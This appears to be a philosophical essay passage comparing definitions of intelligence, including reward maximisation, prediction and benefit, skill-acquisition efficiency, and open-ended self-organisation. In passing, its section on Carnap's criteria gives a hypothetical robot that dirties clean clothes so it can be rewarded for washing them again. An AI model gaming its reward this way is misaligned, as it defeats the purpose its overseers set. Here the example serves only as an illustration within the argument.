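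In a 2018 survey of researchers and engineers, Wang's definition was the most popular of nine, with 56% agreeing or strongly agreeing. Chen considers adaptation too broad a standard because it counts migrating birds and tardigrades, tiny animals that survive freezing, as intelligent. Wang's supporters could answer that evolution did most of the adapting in these cases, and that an animal following an inherited routine does little adapting itself.

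### Before there are goals

In *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015), David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas define intelligence as the process of self-organisation that forms agents, along with their goals and the boundary between them and their surroundings. Suppose three friends meet to play music, and a year later they are a band, with a style, a following and ambitions that none of them had at the start. Legg and Hutter could score the band once it existed, but Weinbaum and Veitas are more interested in how it formed.

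They argue that the usual definition leaves out a step, because an agent has to identify a problem before it can solve one. An all-purpose goal could not fill this gap, since whatever served one part of the goal would harm another. The usual definition also leaves out agents whose goals form as they interact, as the musicians' goals did.

Weinbaum and Veitas accept that their concept "can never be spoken of clearly", and compare it to a baby learning to talk, who has to start before it can speak clearly. But a baby eventually says something that others can check, whereas we can't use their definition to decide which of two processes is more intelligent, or whether a snowflake, which also organises itself, has any intelligence.

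### Predicting and influencing the future

In his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas gives an answer that is easier to apply. He defines intelligence as the ability to predict and influence one's own future, and argues that intelligent things can combine into larger ones that do this better. He relies on what the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry call major evolutionary transitions, such as those from single cells to animals and from solitary insects to colonies. In each transition, parts that could once reproduce alone came to reproduce only as a whole, divided the work and developed new ways to store and pass on information.

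The book's tenth chapter, online as Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, describes individual people as only "smart-ish" and humanity as already superintelligent. In one study, most people couldn't show where a bicycle's frame, pedals and chain go, even if they owned one. Bicycles exist because many people each know part of how to make them. Agüera y Arcas expects AI to form another such partnership, since language models learn from what people have written.

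In a later essay with Evans and colleagues, he writes that intelligence is "high-dimensional and relational, not a single quantity". They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy, so the system was in practice more intelligent than he was. They also claim that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, though the evidence on fruit-eating puts this in doubt. And they cite the voices in reasoning models' transcripts, which became more common in a model training on a single reward. These last two points would be evidence about where intelligence comes from, but they wouldn't show that an intelligent system has no single aim, because a society of specialists can serve one purpose, as the organisms in a man o' war do.

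### Pains that do not add up

Agüera y Arcas separately argues that people who define intelligence as maximising value assume that one number can represent value. In the early 1800s the philosopher Jeremy Bentham drew up a table of pleasures and pains, from food to the love of God, hoping to calculate what people do and what they ought to do. The numbers in such a table would have to rank people's preferences consistently, but Tversky's gamblers had no consistent ranking. The numbers would also have to add up, so that two pains were worse than one.

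The physician Donald Redelmeier, working with Kahneman and others, tested this on people having a colonoscopy while awake. During the procedure, patients used a dial to rate their pain from 0 (none) to 10 (agony). For half of them, the doctor briefly left the tip of the instrument in place at the end, which was unpleasant but hurt less than what had come before. Although this added discomfort to the full procedure, these patients remembered it as less unpleasant than the other patients did, ranked it more favourably among other bad experiences, and were slightly more likely to have another colonoscopy in later years.

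Suppose the ordinary procedure has pain levels of 4, 6 and 8 in successive periods, and the longer one has 4, 6, 8 and 2.

| | Ordinary | Longer |
|---|---|---|
| Total pain | 18 | 20 |
| Average of the worst and last periods | 8 | 5 |

The longer procedure has a higher total but scores lower on the second measure, which Kahneman found to be a good guide to how people remember pain. The researchers described their result as a failure of memory. Agüera y Arcas objects that it is a failure only if pain ought to be judged by its total.

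He is right about that, but the experiment doesn't rule out value being a single number. The average of the worst and last periods is also a single number, and someone minimising it would consistently prefer the longer procedure. The experiment does contradict any theory that gives each painful period a negative reward and adds them up. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assigns a utility to a whole history and doesn't restrict how its parts combine.

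### The ant on the tent

In the chapter, Agüera y Arcas considers an ant, which can die of hunger, heat, cold, poison and much else. He pictures how good the ant's situation is as the height of a tent, which is pegged to the ground wherever one of these dangers would kill the ant. The ant has to keep off the ground, but it has no reason to head for one particular spot. Going too far in any direction is fatal, and even eating too much would eventually burst it. He argues that the edges are real but the shape of the tent between them is largely arbitrary. Intelligence brings freedom because an animal that predicts well knows where the edges are and can safely wander closer to them, as circus performers do.

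Companies, similarly, can fail in ways other than running out of money. Enron collapsed after people found out that it was cheating, and Luddites burned down a mill in Lancashire. The triviality problem also applies to companies. An observer who assumes that a long-lived company must have been maximising something could make a case for profit, the number of employees or even the number of complaints, since a growing firm with mediocre products receives more complaints every year.

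Agüera y Arcas also tries to prove that living things can't be maximising any consistent value. He argues that an ant that always climbs can never get back to where it started, but living things do go in loops. The proof fails because an ant's choices aren't the only thing that moves it. An ant that eats, gets hungry and eats again has gone in a loop, but it chose only the way up, and its metabolism brought it down. An ant that plans ahead may also choose to go down for a while, by crossing cold ground to reach food. He warns that a tent that changed shape at every step would explain nothing, but hunger changes in a regular way that biologists can measure. The proof needs a loop made up entirely of choices, with everything else staying the same. Tversky's students made choices that formed such a loop, but a foraging ant generally doesn't.

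The picture of the tent doesn't depend on the proof. Like Simon's house-seller, the ant needs a situation that is good enough. But what happens in the middle of the tent affects natural selection more than Agüera y Arcas suggests. For example, one moth may leave ten times as many offspring as another that lives equally long.

### Four criteria and a preferred definition

Chen judges definitions by four criteria from Carnap. A definition should resemble the everyday concept, be exact, be fruitful (lead to tests and general laws) and be as simple as the other three allow. Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be simple and exact, but it would no longer be about intelligence. Some loss of resemblance is acceptable, as when zoologists made "fish" a more fruitful concept by excluding whales.

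By these criteria, maximising reward is among the simplest definitions, but it does not closely resemble what people usually mean by intelligence. A robot rewarded for washing dirty clothes might dirty clean ones to wash them again, which few people would call intelligent. People and machines are also hard to test by the same reward. In a video game, the machine plays for points, while a person may give up points to have more fun.

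Defining intelligence as prediction makes it easier to test, but it counts a weather-forecasting system as intelligent. It also can't distinguish between two people who both expect rain when only one of them takes an umbrella. Chen's preferred definition is therefore the ability "to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". Suppose two people foresee a good olive harvest. One puts off buying oil until the price falls, while the other reserves the oil presses early and makes a fortune renting them out. The second person is more intelligent by this definition because she gained more from an equally good prediction.

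Benefiting has two parts, thinking of possible actions and judging how good their results would be. Prediction can be a quick reaction to events or unprompted planning. Chen concludes that today's AI agents aren't intelligent, because they only react to input and pursue no benefit. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the agents that Evans and colleagues describe, which divide a task among copies of themselves and combine the results. Even a chess program does both parts of benefiting, since it generates possible moves and evaluates the positions they lead to.

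### Four hard cases

The table applies each definition to cases where people's intuitions are uncertain. The chess program is one that has stopped learning.

| Intelligence as | Bacterium | Chess program | Ant colony | Person with no settled goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward across all environments | Very low | Very low | Has a score if we treat it as one agent | Low if she ignores the reward |
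| Efficiency in acquiring skills | Almost none | None | Some | As high as her ability to learn |
| Adapting with too little knowledge | A little | None | Some | Yes |
| The process that forms agents and goals | In its evolution | In the work of its designers | In how ants become a colony | In how she comes to want things |
| Predicting and influencing the future | Yes | Only within the game | Yes | Yes |
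| Predicting and benefiting | No | No, according to Chen | Doubtful | Depends on what counts as a benefit to her |

A bacterium looking for sugar compares the current concentration with that of a few seconds ago. If the concentration is rising, the bacterium tends to keep swimming. If not, it turns in a random direction. Agüera y Arcas sees this as a simple prediction that there is more sugar ahead, and as an attempt to influence the future. Chen thinks a definition is faulty if it includes bacteria, since we don't usually call them intelligent. But people once commonly called whales fish, so this objection is only as strong as the case for keeping the everyday concept of intelligence.

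The ant colony is a problem for the tent account. A worker that dies defending the nest leaves her own tent to maintain the colony's. Agüera y Arcas can say that the colony is the intelligent thing here, but then he needs a way to tell which tent matters, and an argument about a single ant doesn't provide one.

A woman who has just retired might try painting, then a choir, then local politics, without knowing what she is looking for. Bostrom, whom Agüera y Arcas quotes, allows that people may have no top goal. Chollet's definition still applies to her, because a tester can set her tasks and see how fast she learns. Chen's definition is harder to apply, because whether the choir did her any good depends on values she is still forming. Weinbaum and Veitas's definition fits her best, because it treats working out what to want as part of intelligence rather than a precondition for it.

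### Is there an objective after all?

Supporters of the single-objective view can reply that these definitions only change what intelligent agents maximise. An agent could minimise its prediction errors, learn as efficiently as possible or try to survive as long as it can.

Prediction error is the easiest to read as maximisation. Chen cites researchers who treat it as a negative reward, so an agent that predicts well is also maximising reward. But an agent that wanted only to avoid surprises could shut itself in a dark, silent room and stay there. Critics call this the dark room problem, and it is a reason to add something to prediction. Chen adds benefit and Agüera y Arcas adds influence, but neither says how to weigh the addition against prediction. Without a weighting, we can't compare a superb forecaster who gains little with a poor one who gains a lot. A fixed weighting would make the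 definition exact, but it would also turn intelligence into a single quantity again.

Efficiency is different because the examiner measures it and the learner need not aim for it. A child who picks up French quickly may never have thought about efficiency. Chollet's definition can therefore score a learner without assuming she has an objective, and it is still fairly exact. But each task needs its own scoring rule, so the tester has to supply many small objectives. Wang's definition also requires no single aim, but it is harder to apply because we need a standard for judging whether a system made good use of too little time. Russell and Subramanian's standard was expected utility.

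The reply applies exactly to survival. If the ant's utility is 1 when it is alive and 0 when it is dead, it maximises expected utility by maximising its chance of staying alive. But when the ant is out of danger, this function predicts almost nothing about what it will do, because nearly all its options are equally good. The function also wrongly predicts that the circus performer will stay off the high wire, because she would be more likely to survive if she did. The reply shows that their behaviour can be described as maximising, which is the descriptive claim, but leaves open whether maximising is what makes the ant or the performer intelligent.

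The reply does not apply at all to Weinbaum and Veitas's definition. While the musicians are still forming a band, there is no band that could have an objective or that an examiner could score.
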